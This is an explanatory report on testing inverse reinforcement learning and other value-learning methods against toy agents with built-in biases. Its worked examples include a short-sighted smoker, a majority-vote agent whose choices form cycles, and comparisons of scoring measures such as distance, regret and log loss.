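# Testing value-learning methods on toy models of irrational humans

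## What a toy human is and why researchers test on one

Value learning is the attempt to infer what an agent values from its behaviour, or from other evidence, so that a machine can act on those values. The alternative is to write the values down by hand, which is hard even for narrow tasks. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by Dragan (2024), gives the example of a self-driving car at a double line. Crossing the line is illegal in California, but sometimes anyone would want the car to cross it, and an engineer who writes the car's objective has to define when.

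The main technical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates an agent's reward function from its observed actions. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent values it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, in which Google Maps engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent.

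But people's choices don't always show what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes that people mostly do what they want will conclude that this person wants to smoke. The observer will also correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow, so checking the prediction won't reveal the mistake. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), told the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that to work out what people are trying to do, one has to work out how they are trying to do it.

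A machine that only copies the smoker doesn't need to work out what the smoker values. Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes such imitation, which can at best match human performance, from the aim of finding a function that a machine could pursue better than people do. Shah adds in the discussion below the essay that the machine needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do.

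A toy human is a small artificial agent whose values and mistakes an experimenter has written down in full. Researchers run a value-learning method on the agent's behaviour and check whether it recovers the values they put in.

### The parts of the agent

Most toy humans act in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

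A very small MDP can represent the smoker's choice (the numbers here are invented). In the evening, the smoker either smokes or abstains. Smoking gives an immediate reward of 2, but the next day is bad, with reward −5, with probability 0.8; otherwise it is ordinary, with reward 0. Abstaining gives an immediate reward of 0 and always leads to an ordinary day, and in either case the episode ends after that next day.

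A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. "Always abstain" is a policy, and so is "smoke on 17 percent of evenings". To find the best one, the agent needs the value of each option with its consequences included, and the Bellman equation supplies it:

$$V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, and $V(s)$ is the value of the best action. With $\gamma=0.9$, smoking is worth $2+0.9\times(0.8\times(-5)+0.2\times 0)=-1.6$ and abstaining is worth 0, so a rational agent with these values abstains. In longer problems, $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts from any guess at $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the guesses converge to the single solution.

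An agent that always takes the best option is awkward to learn from. It never wavers, so one observed cigarette would rule out every reward function on which abstaining is strictly better, and an observer who has seen both choices in the same state has almost nothing left. The usual repair is to make the agent Boltzmann-rational, so that it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

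$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ the smoker tosses a coin. At $\beta=1$ the smoker, whose two options are worth −1.6 and 0, smokes on about 17 percent of evenings, and at $\beta=3$ on fewer than 1 percent. (Where several choices follow one another, $V$ must also allow for the agent's own later noise, and researchers do this in slightly different ways. With a single choice the question does not arise.)

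Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on temporary shocks to taste that the observer cannot see. Much of the IRL literature instead treats the randomness as part of how the agent chooses. Both versions give the same probabilities and make serious mistakes rare, so neither fits a daily smoker who wants to quit but makes a serious mistake nearly every time.

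The planner is the function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call a planner rational if it always returns a policy with the highest expected value, and irrational if it fails to do so for at least one reward function. By that definition the Boltzmann planner is mildly irrational, though its errors have no particular direction.

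If the smoker's reward function stays the same and only the planner changes, so that it ignores the next day, the planner compares a reward of 2 for smoking with 0 for not smoking. At $\beta=1$, the agent then smokes on 88 percent of evenings. The bad day still has a reward of −5, but this doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Suppose a learner observes this agent. It is given the cigarette's reward of 2 and must estimate the reward $x$ of a bad day, assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$. Under that assumption, smoking on 88 percent of evenings implies a gap of 2 between the options, so the learner solves $2+0.72x=2$ and gets $x=0$, which would mean that the smoker does not mind bad days. The mismatch between the learner's model of how the agent chooses and how the agent actually chooses is called misspecification. A machine that acted on this estimate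 would hand over the cigarette. Under the original rewards, with the next day discounted at $\gamma=0.9$, that leaves the smoker 1.6 worse off each evening, a loss researchers call regret.

More data would not help, because the wrong answer fits the behaviour perfectly. In this MDP, a short-sighted agent who hates bad days smokes as often as a far-sighted agent who is indifferent to them, so the reward function is not identifiable even from unlimited behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that several pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour. Standard IRL chooses among these pairs by assuming noisy but otherwise optimal planning over the whole future, and the paper cites a good deal of psychology research against that assumption.

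### Why not test on people

Chan and colleagues give two reasons why testing a method on real people cannot show whether it copes with human biases. An experimenter cannot assign a person one chosen bias, because people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Nobody knows the person's actual reward function either, so there is no ground truth to check the method's answer against.

Asking people what they value does not solve the second problem. Suppose subjects described their rewards, and a method was tested on whether it could predict those descriptions from the subjects' behaviour. The descriptions would themselves be human behaviour, open to bias, and the experimenters would need a theory of how people report their values to interpret them. If that theory were wrong, the test would favour methods that shared its error.

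With real participants, researchers can measure how well a method predicts behaviour, but not whether the rewards it infers are right. Kim and colleagues took public data on 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and fitted a form of IRL that allows for limited foresight. On episodes held back from fitting, its top prediction matched the participant's action 64.7 percent of the time, against 54.9 percent for the standard method. But a plain imitation method, which learns no reward function, reached 68.9 percent, so predictive accuracy doesn't show whether the inferred rewards are right. The rewards from the two IRL methods correlated at about 0.75, but this agreement doesn't show that either is correct. To test whether they could recover one measure of foresight, the researchers generated artificial behaviour from their fitted models, and from it they recovered the ranking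 of participants on that measure with a correlation of 0.90.

Researchers who train systems on human ratings and comparisons face the same problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that engineers mostly learn a reward model when they do not know the true reward, so they cannot evaluate the model directly. Instead, they train a system with the learned reward and ask people whether they like the results. Since the training data also came from human approval, whatever fooled the raters the first time is likely to fool them again. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons, therefore uses simulated humans with a known reward and a range of built-in irrationalities.

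Psychologists use a similar method. Wilson and Collins (2019) advise modellers to generate "fake" data from their models before drawing conclusions from real data, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The tutorial *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* uses the example of a virtual agent that revises its estimates at a rate of 0.2 and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=3$. A sound fitting procedure should return values close to these.

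In that exercise, the researcher fits the same model that generated the data. Tests of value learning often deliberately generate the data with a different model from the one being fitted. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, a short forum post by orthonormal (2017), explains why. It argues that a toy model of human psychology is useful for seeing whether an approach that works on an idealised rational agent "might robustly fail when faced with a more realistically constructed agent". The post came out of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group. Orthonormal describes the post as half-formed. It offers one example, an agent that decides by majority vote among three preference orderings, and reports no experiment.

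### The steps of a test

A full test runs as follows, though many published studies stop before the last step.

1. **Fix the values.** The experimenter writes the reward function and keeps it as the answer key. For the smoker this includes the −5 for a bad day.
2. **Write the planner.** This is where the bias goes in, as an explicit rule for turning rewards into choices.
3. **Generate behaviour.** The agent acts in its MDP, and the experimenter records states and actions. The learner receives the record and usually the transition probabilities, but never the reward function.
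4. **Run the learner.** Some methods return a single reward function. Bayesian methods return a probability for every candidate, and in a small enough MDP a computer can calculate these exactly, as Chan and colleagues did, so that shortcuts in the calculation do not pass for effects of the bias.
5. **Score the result.** The experimenter compares the estimate with the answer key, or lets a machine act on the estimate and measures the regret.
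6. **Vary the bias.** The experimenter changes its kind and its strength, and includes an agent with no bias as a baseline. A learner that fails on the baseline as well has some other fault.
7. **Compare the agent with people.** Someone has to check that people show the bias in roughly the form the planner gives it. No amount of simulation can do this.

### Failures count for more than passes

Value learning is about as easy as it gets in a toy world, because the MDP is tiny, the learner is usually given its rules, and behaviour takes almost no effort to generate. If a method is said to recover the values of imperfect agents but infers that the smoker above does not mind bad days, that claim is false as stated. It would be odd to expect the method to do better on a person whose short-sightedness is mixed with many other things.

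A failure can mean less than this if the toy human has a bias that no person has, since the method then loses little by missing it. It can also mean less if the behaviour doesn't provide enough information to determine the answer, since any learner working from the same record would have to guess. The smoker is an example of the second case. There, the test exposes the learner's assumption about planning and its confidence in an answer that depends on that assumption.

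Passing a test on a toy human shows only that a method can handle the biases the experimenter thought to include, at the strengths they tried. The test can also easily be too easy, because the same person often writes both the planner and the learner's model of it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions (2022)* openly uses such a test, but only as a first stage, where it checks each learner on data generated by the preference model that the learner assumes. This stage can rule out methods that fail and show which ones are worth testing under harder conditions.

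Switching from simulated to human feedback has hurt some methods more than others. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), learning succeeded on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with synthetic feedback but failed with human feedback. The researchers attributed the difference to raters' errors and to a gap between what the raters wanted and what the game's score rewards, but with real people they could not directly check which was responsible. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that its own method performed only slightly differently with simulated and human ratings, even though the human raters often gave different marks to attempts that scored about the same. It also cites a review of methods that learn from human preferences, covering 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested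 with human participants other than their own authors.

An experimenter also cannot skip the comparison by using a finished model of human choice as the toy. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, the cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths (2021) say that engineers ask for such a model and have to be told that none exists.

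## A first test by hand: an agent ruled by majority vote

The agent that orthonormal proposed is simple enough to test with pencil and paper. Every action in its world leads to one known outcome, so it doesn't need to weigh risks or plan ahead. Instead of the reward function that other toy humans have, it has three preference orderings, each ranking all the outcomes from best to worst. If one of the available outcomes dominates the others on at least two of the orderings, the agent always takes the action that leads there. Otherwise, it picks at random among all the available actions. Orthonormal calls the agent a "moral democracy", in which each ordering acts as a subagent with one vote.

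The three orderings are this agent's values, and the voting rule is its planner. Each ordering is consistent by itself, but the vote can produce circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No reward function fits that pattern, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. A learner that returns a reward function will therefore get something wrong about such an agent, and the experimenter has to decide which mistakes matter.

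The post suggests that, at minimum, if all three orderings rank outcome X above outcome Y, a machine that has learned from the agent should not bring about Y when it could have brought about X. This requirement is easy to defend because it applies only where the orderings agree, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide what the agent "really" values where they disagree.

### Four outcomes and six choices

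Suppose there are four outcomes, and the orderings, best first, are (A, D, B, C), (B, C, A, D) and (C, A, D, B). *Unanimity Overruled* by Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) uses these orderings in a voting example, with different letters. The calculations about learning were done for this report and come from neither source.

| Choice | A, D, B, C | B, C, A, D | C, A, D, B | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
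| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| A or C | A | C | C | C |
| A or D | A | A | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| B or D | D | B | D | D |
| C or D | D | C | C | C |

With three orderings and no ties, every pair has a majority, so the agent never picks at random between two outcomes. But its choices still form a cycle, because it picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

All the orderings rank A above D, but they agree on no other pair, so the machine passes if it never brings about D when A is available. This test is lenient, since a learner that ignored the data and ranked the outcomes at random would pass half the time. The agent itself would still fail. When offered all four outcomes at once, it picks at random because none dominates, so it ends up with D a quarter of the time even though A was available. A machine that copied the agent faithfully would do the same.

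### What a Boltzmann learner infers

Suppose a learner assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ and estimates a value $v$ for each outcome. For a choice between outcomes X and Y, the Boltzmann formula gives X a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(v_X-v_Y)})$. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed choices most probable. In this model, those values make the predicted number of times each outcome is chosen equal the actual number.

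Suppose first that the learner sees all six pairs equally often. In each round of six choices, A and C win twice, and B and D win once. By symmetry, A and C get the same value, and so do B and D. A then has an even chance against C and probability $p$ of beating each of B and D, so $0.5+2p=2$ and $p=0.75$. These three-to-one odds correspond to a value gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

The learner passes because it ranks A above D, but its answer describes the agent poorly. It gives B a 25 percent chance of being chosen over C, although the agent always chooses B, and it rates A and C equally, although the agent always chooses C over A.

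Balanced data lead to a pass whatever the three orderings are. Suppose all three rank X above Y. Whenever Y beats some other outcome Z, at least two orderings have Y above Z, and those two must also have X above Z, so X beats Z as well. X therefore wins every comparison that Y wins, and it wins the one between them too. When every pair is equally common, the Boltzmann fit ranks outcomes by their number of wins, so X comes out above Y. (For some agents the best-fitting gaps are infinite, but a mild penalty on large values leaves the order the same.)

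An observer of everyday behaviour has no such guarantee of balance. Suppose the learner only ever sees the agent choose D over B, B over C and C over A. These choices fit the ranking D, B, C, A without error, so nothing in them suggests that the agent is irrational. The learner therefore ranks D first and A last. A machine that acts on this ranking fails because it will bring about D when it could have brought about A.

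The learner will also be confident, because widening the gaps between the values only improves the fit. Its predictions for the three pairs it was not trained on (A or B, A or D, C or D) are all wrong. But it would score perfectly if an experimenter tested it on further choices from the three pairs it was trained on.

The failure can occur even when the data include the choice between A and D. If all six pairs appear, but D–B, B–C and C–A come up more than about 2.2 times as often as the others, the fit still puts D above A, even though A beats D every time in the data.

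### What choices between pairs leave out

If we change one ordering from (A, D, B, C) to (D, A, B, C), A still beats D by two to one and the other five results stay the same, so the altered agent makes the same choice from every pair as the original. But its orderings no longer all rank A over D, so a machine that brought about D instead of A would break the rule for the original agent and not for the altered one. A learner can't tell which agent it is watching from choices between pairs, however much data it has. This is harmless in this example because the learner can satisfy the rule for both agents by choosing A.

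Whether larger menus would help distinguish the two agents depends on what "dominates" means, and the post's wording allows two readings. On one reading, an outcome dominates if it beats each rival by some majority, not necessarily the same one each time. The agent's choice from any menu then depends only on the pairwise results. These are the same for both agents, so they choose alike from every menu.

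Alternatively, the rule might require an outcome to be top of the menu on two orderings at once. The two agents then behave differently on only one of the eleven menus with two or more outcomes, the menu of A, B and D. The original agent has A on top in two orderings and always takes it. For the altered agent, each of the three outcomes is top of one ordering, so it picks at random. An experimenter who turns the post into code has to choose a reading, and that choice determines whether the agent's behaviour holds any information about this case of unanimity.

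### The same problem in elections

Three voters with consistent rankings, like the three inside Orthonormal's agent, can produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Voting theorists call this circular majority Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

Elections can fail in the same way as the learner that saw only three pairs. Suppose a committee whose members hold the three original orderings votes on two options at a time and drops the loser. C beats A, B beats C, and D beats B, so the committee ends up with D, although every member prefers A to D. Nehring and colleagues cite this as a well-known result and describe a version in which the committee builds a ranking. It places D over B, B over C and C over A, each by a two-thirds majority. The ranking has to be consistent, so D must go above A without a vote on that pair. The learner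 also puts D above A, because its values are numbers and it has already put D above B, B above C and C above A.

This can't happen with only three options. To rank Y above X when everyone prefers X, the committee would need a majority for Y over Z and another for Z over X. Among three voters, any two majorities share a member, and that member would have to rank Y above X. With four options the chain has three links, and three majorities need not have a member in common. Nehring and colleagues also prove that, for rankings, some order of voting always respects unanimity. A committee can therefore avoid the problem by choosing a suitable order, much as an experimenter can avoid it by choosing which pairs to show.

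Voters who look ahead can also avoid this outcome. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, finds that when each vote eliminates an option, strategic voters never end with one that they all rank below another. In the committee above, members who foresee that B will lose to D treat a vote for B as a vote for D, and the outcome is C. Giving the subagents this foresight would create a different toy human.

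### Circular choices in people

Orthonormal wrote of the agent that a human brain "is not even as simple as that toy model of irrationality". According to the post, people have some heuristics for judging how desirable outcomes are, and a value learner should infer them. But it can't assume that people always take the action their heuristics favour, or that the heuristics use all the important information. If a method fails on this agent, how much that matters for people depends partly on whether they also make circular choices.

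May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported circular preferences and proposed a theory, similar to the toy agent, in which they appear when people judge options by many criteria. May argued that utility theory could not even approximately represent people's preferences in many economic situations.

People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so some circles will turn up by accident. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore used a standard called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they should choose X over Z at least half the time. Tversky counted May's experiment among several earlier ones that had found no significant violation of this standard.

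In his first experiment, Tversky tried to produce a cycle of preferences with five gambles, running from a 7/24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of \$4.00 in equal steps. The cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose by payoff between neighbouring gambles and by probability between distant ones. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight showed signs of this in a preliminary session and went on to make each choice 20 times over five weeks.

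Six of the eight participants violated the standard, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. When two gambles were adjacent in payoff, one participant chose the one with the higher payoff 75 to 85 percent of the time, but chose the \$5.00 gamble over the \$4.00 gamble only 15 percent of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

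These circles don't come from a majority vote. The rule Tversky had in mind ignores small differences on the more important dimension but counts large ones, and it can produce a circle even when there are only two dimensions. The difference is clear in a further experiment, where students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky built the profiles so that whenever one applicant was stronger in intellect, the other was stronger in both other qualities. A majority vote among the three qualities would always go against the more intellectual applicant, so the choices would never form a circle.

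The students did choose against intellect when the applicants had similar profiles. They took the less intellectual applicant in 39 of 45 choices between one pair of neighbouring profiles, but in only 2 of 45 between the two most distant profiles. Tversky had selected these 15 students from 36 for showing roughly this pattern, and they had been told that intellect mattered most. So the experiment can't show that people in general don't vote among criteria, but it does show that circular choices can come from a rule other than majority vote.

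Some people seem to decide by majority at times. *The majority rule in individual decision making* (2006) reports four studies of when people choose the option that is better on most cues. How much people used the rule depended on the format of the information and the way they had to respond. Splitting a cue into several, or regrouping the cues, changed people's choices by changing which option seemed to win on most of them. Orthonormal's agent always has the same three voters, but if a new description of the options can add a voter, an experimenter who wants a realistic version also has to model how the options are described.

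### Voting or taking turns

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, challenged the evidence for circular preferences altogether. In their example, a student, Jim, meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places on campus. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, and equally often chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Averaged over the week, her choices are circular and violate Tversky's standard, even though her ranking is consistent at every moment. This happens because she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place.

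The adviser and orthonormal's agent can have the same three orderings. In the adviser they take turns, and in the agent they vote. Regenwetter and colleagues use a test that can tell these apart. If someone always has some consistent ranking, then whenever they rank A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. This limits the probabilities:

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1$$

For Jim's adviser, the left side is $2/3+2/3-1/3$, which is exactly 1, so she satisfies the condition. The majority-vote agent always takes A over B and B over C, and never takes A over C. Its left side is therefore 2, which violates the condition, and a modest number of repeated choices would be enough to show this.

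Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight participants and found only one significant violation. Tversky's original analysis had also used the wrong statistical distribution for hypotheses made of inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues credit a 1985 reanalysis with showing that, under the right distribution, only one of Tversky's violations of the weaker standard was significant. They then tested 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, including data from May's study, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

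They also ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles, one of them an updated version of Tversky's set. Only one student violated the condition significantly, in two of the sets. Low power does not easily explain this result, because in simulations the test caught 76.6 percent of artificial data sets drawn from probabilities that broke the condition.

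But passing the test does not show that a person never chooses in circles. An agent could follow the circular majority vote on one occasion in three and toss a coin on the others. It would choose A over B with probability $1/3+1/3$, and likewise B over C and C over A. Jim's adviser chooses with the same frequencies. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might account for their data, though they think their simpler model would be hard for any competitor to beat. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes their approach, which treats each choice as a fresh random draw from a mixture of preferences.

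Later results are mixed. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which the rule "take the one more likely to pay more" produces a cycle. For example, three lotteries that were not in the experiment have equally likely prizes of (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine combinations of prizes. This is close to a majority vote with the combinations as voters. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preference over such lotteries, even after they allow for some explanations based on consistent but variable preferences.

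In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambling task and found many individuals who predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. That is weaker evidence, since Jim's adviser violates it too. *Testing Transitivity* (2021) points out that a researcher who wants to establish a true circle has to rule out random error, changing preferences and differences between individuals.

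Outside specially built gambles, circles seem to be rare. In *Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021), people chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Few showed circles, and models with consistent preferences best described most of them. *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior* gave people the same questionnaires twice and found recurring circles for one person on one of the questionnaires, whereas Orthonormal's agent would repeat its circle every time.

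On this evidence, few people behave like a strict majority-vote agent across ordinary choices. A person with three orderings more plausibly switches between them, which makes one part of the learner's task easier because choices between pairs now reveal which preferences are unanimous. If each agent uses its three orderings equally often, the original agent always chooses A over D, while the altered agent does so only two-thirds of the time.

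Even when the voters take turns, a learner that sees only D against B, B against C and C against A still draws the wrong conclusion. The first option in each pair now wins two-thirds of the time, and a Boltzmann model fits this perfectly with a gap of $\ln 2$ at each step. The three gaps add up, so the learner concludes that the agent would choose D over A eight times in nine. In fact, the agent would never choose D over A, and its preferences are not circular at any moment.

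## Deciding what the agent's true values are and how to score recovery

An experimenter who builds a toy human also has to define its true values, so that a method's answers can be scored against them. Orthonormal's voting agent had no reward function, so the definition was one rule about unanimous preferences. Most toy humans do have a reward function. An experimenter who uses it as the definition is still deciding which parts of the agent are values and which are mistakes, and often can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether that decision was right.

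### An answer key for each kind of agent

One of Chan and colleagues' agents is loss-averse, meaning it gives losses more weight than equal gains. Its planner replaces each reward $r$ with $\log(1+r)$ for a gain or $-c\log(1+|r|)$ for a loss, then plans perfectly with the new numbers. Chan and colleagues count $r$ as the agent's reward and the replacement as its bias. They note that the agent acts exactly as a rational agent would if the new numbers were its real rewards.

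Suppose $c=2$ and someone offers this agent an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10. The agent refuses. Under the original rewards, the bet is worth 1 on average, so a machine that accepts it for the agent helps the agent. Under the replaced rewards, the bet is worth about $-1.1$, so the same machine harms the agent. An experimenter who calls the loss aversion a mistake is making a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. Such an assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

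The experimenter also has to choose whether the agent's true values are its basic rewards or the preferences that follow from them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated only because she doesn't want flu. An IRL system that watches her might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She does prefer to be vaccinated, but only because she finds staying free of flu rewarding, and if she were already immune, the vaccine would be worth almost nothing to her. De Font-Reaulx also describes someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking hardly affects health. It is debatable whether a machine should help this person smoke or go by what they would want if they knew better, but in a toy model the experimenter can define either as the correct answer.

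If the agent's ranking changes over time, the experimenter has to choose which moment's ranking to treat as its true values. Suppose that in the morning the smoker prefers to abstain that evening, but when the evening comes prefers to smoke. With the numbers used earlier, handing over the cigarette makes the smoker 1.6 worse off by the morning's ranking. Withholding it makes the smoker 2 worse off by the evening's ranking, which ignores the next day. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue for the earlier ranking that self-control is less likely to lapse when someone chooses away from the temptation, and for the later one that people may only appreciate a reward properly in the moment. They conclude that choice patterns alone can't resolve this.

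In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) instead gives the agent two permanent systems, each with its own reward function. The quick system 1 rates a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system 2, which wants to keep to a diet, rates them at −1 and 1. If a machine serves the donut instead of the smoothie, the agent gains 1 by system 1's reward function and loses 2 by system 2's. Peysakhovich sees it as an advantage that the model makes it unambiguous whether an intervention helps, provided that system 2's reward is the person's true one, which is again the normative assumption.

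### Scores that disagree

After deciding what the agent's true values are, the experimenter has to measure how far an estimate is from them. Suppose an agent can go to a café, a donut shop or a bench, which it values at 3, 2 and 0. The table shows scores for three estimates of these values.

| Estimate (café, donut, bench) | Distance from (3, 2, 0) | Cosine similarity | Order correct? | Regret, same environment | Regret, new environment |
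|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3.1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.98 | No | 1 | 0 |
| (30, 20, 0) | 32 | 1.00 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.91 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

Distance here is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and cosine similarity is 1 when the lists are in exact proportion. For the last two columns, a machine acts on the estimate. It chooses among the three places in the same environment, and in the new environment it chooses between the donut shop and a coin toss that leads to either the café or the bench.

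The first estimate is the closest by distance, but it sends the machine to the donut shop at a loss of 1. The second is about 32 away, but it loses nothing in either environment or any other, because multiplying every reward by ten never changes which policy is best. The third has the places in the right order, so it meets every ordinal constraint (such as "never choose the donut shop when the café is available"). But it rates the donut shop too low, so in the new environment the machine takes the coin toss, worth 1.5 on average, instead of a guaranteed 2.

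In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) score recovery by the squared distance between reward parameters. A machine infers a reward function instead of copying behaviour because it may have to act somewhere new. Hong and colleagues could not put any limit on the loss in an unknown environment, so they measured the error in the reward itself, even though the aim of acting well somewhere new would seem to favour regret. Some environments magnify small errors. For example, an estimate that is wrong only in rating the bench at 0.1 looks excellent, but a machine that uses it to choose between one visit to the café and forty to the bench picks the bench and loses 3. They concede that distance is imperfect, since a reward function may not change smoothly with its parameters.

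Another problem with distance, shown by the (30, 20, 0) estimate, is that it penalises differences that could never affect a decision. An experimenter who has some idea of where the machine will work can avoid both problems by measuring regret across a range of likely environments. That seems the better score when it is available, though it depends on the range being realistic.

The usual score for Bayesian methods is log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gives to the true reward function. It rewards confidence in the right answer but ignores which wrong answers the learner thinks likely. Suppose one learner gives the true rewards, (3, 2, 0), a probability of 0.45 and gives (2, 3, 0) a probability of 0.55, for a log loss of 0.80. Another gives the true rewards 0.2 and (3, 1, 0) 0.8, for a log loss of 1.61. The first learner scores better, but a machine that maximises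 average reward under its probabilities wrongly goes to the donut shop, which it rates at 2.55 against 2.45 for the café. Under the second learner's probabilities, the machine goes to the café.

These conflicts also appear in published results. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who plan three, five or seven steps ahead while merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Assigning equal probability to all four gives a log loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.386. Bayesian inference had a log loss of 1.383 with the seven-step driver, so it learned almost nothing, compared with 0.690 with the three-step driver.

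They also ran a method that produces a single estimate. They scored it by cosine similarity and by the return a car earned when it acted on the estimate, scaled so that higher is better.

| Steps planned ahead | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The three-step driver was the best to learn from as measured by cosine similarity, and the five-step driver was the best as measured by return, though the gap in return between them is small. The last row is more informative, because an estimate that pointed in largely the wrong direction still produced fairly good driving. In a task where most reasonable reward functions lead to similar behaviour, low regret is weak evidence that a learner has found the right one.

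### Whether an irrational chooser contains a rational one

Economists face a version of the answer-key problem with real people, because they want to judge policies by people's preferences, but people's choices conflict. In a well-known experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of \$7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that even if the difference is irrational, it doesn't show whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

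Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistency as the result of mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues describe Kőszegi and Rabin as doing this for mistaken beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people prefer more money to less and better odds to worse, and use choices between bets to work out what someone believes. Suppose an agent would rather win \$10 if a fair coin lands tails than have a 60 percent chance of \$10. It must think tails is more than 60 percent likely, which Kőszegi and Rabin would call a revealed mistake in beliefs. They then work out what the agent would have chosen with correct beliefs.

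The assumption about money is essential here, because an agent that also enjoys seeing tails may have made no mistake. According to Bernheim and Rangel, Kőszegi and Rabin themselves argue that choices alone cannot identify preferences. For a toy human with false beliefs, their approach implies that the answer key should list the choices the agent would make if it had true beliefs, and that the learner should be told the assumption about money.

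Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a similar correction for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and is loss-averse, then removes both distortions and chooses a treatment based on the preferences that remain. This is very close to fitting a biased planner and keeping only the reward function. If this is the right way to treat people, then the reward function written into a toy human represents its true values, and regret or log loss against that function is a meaningful measure of recovery.

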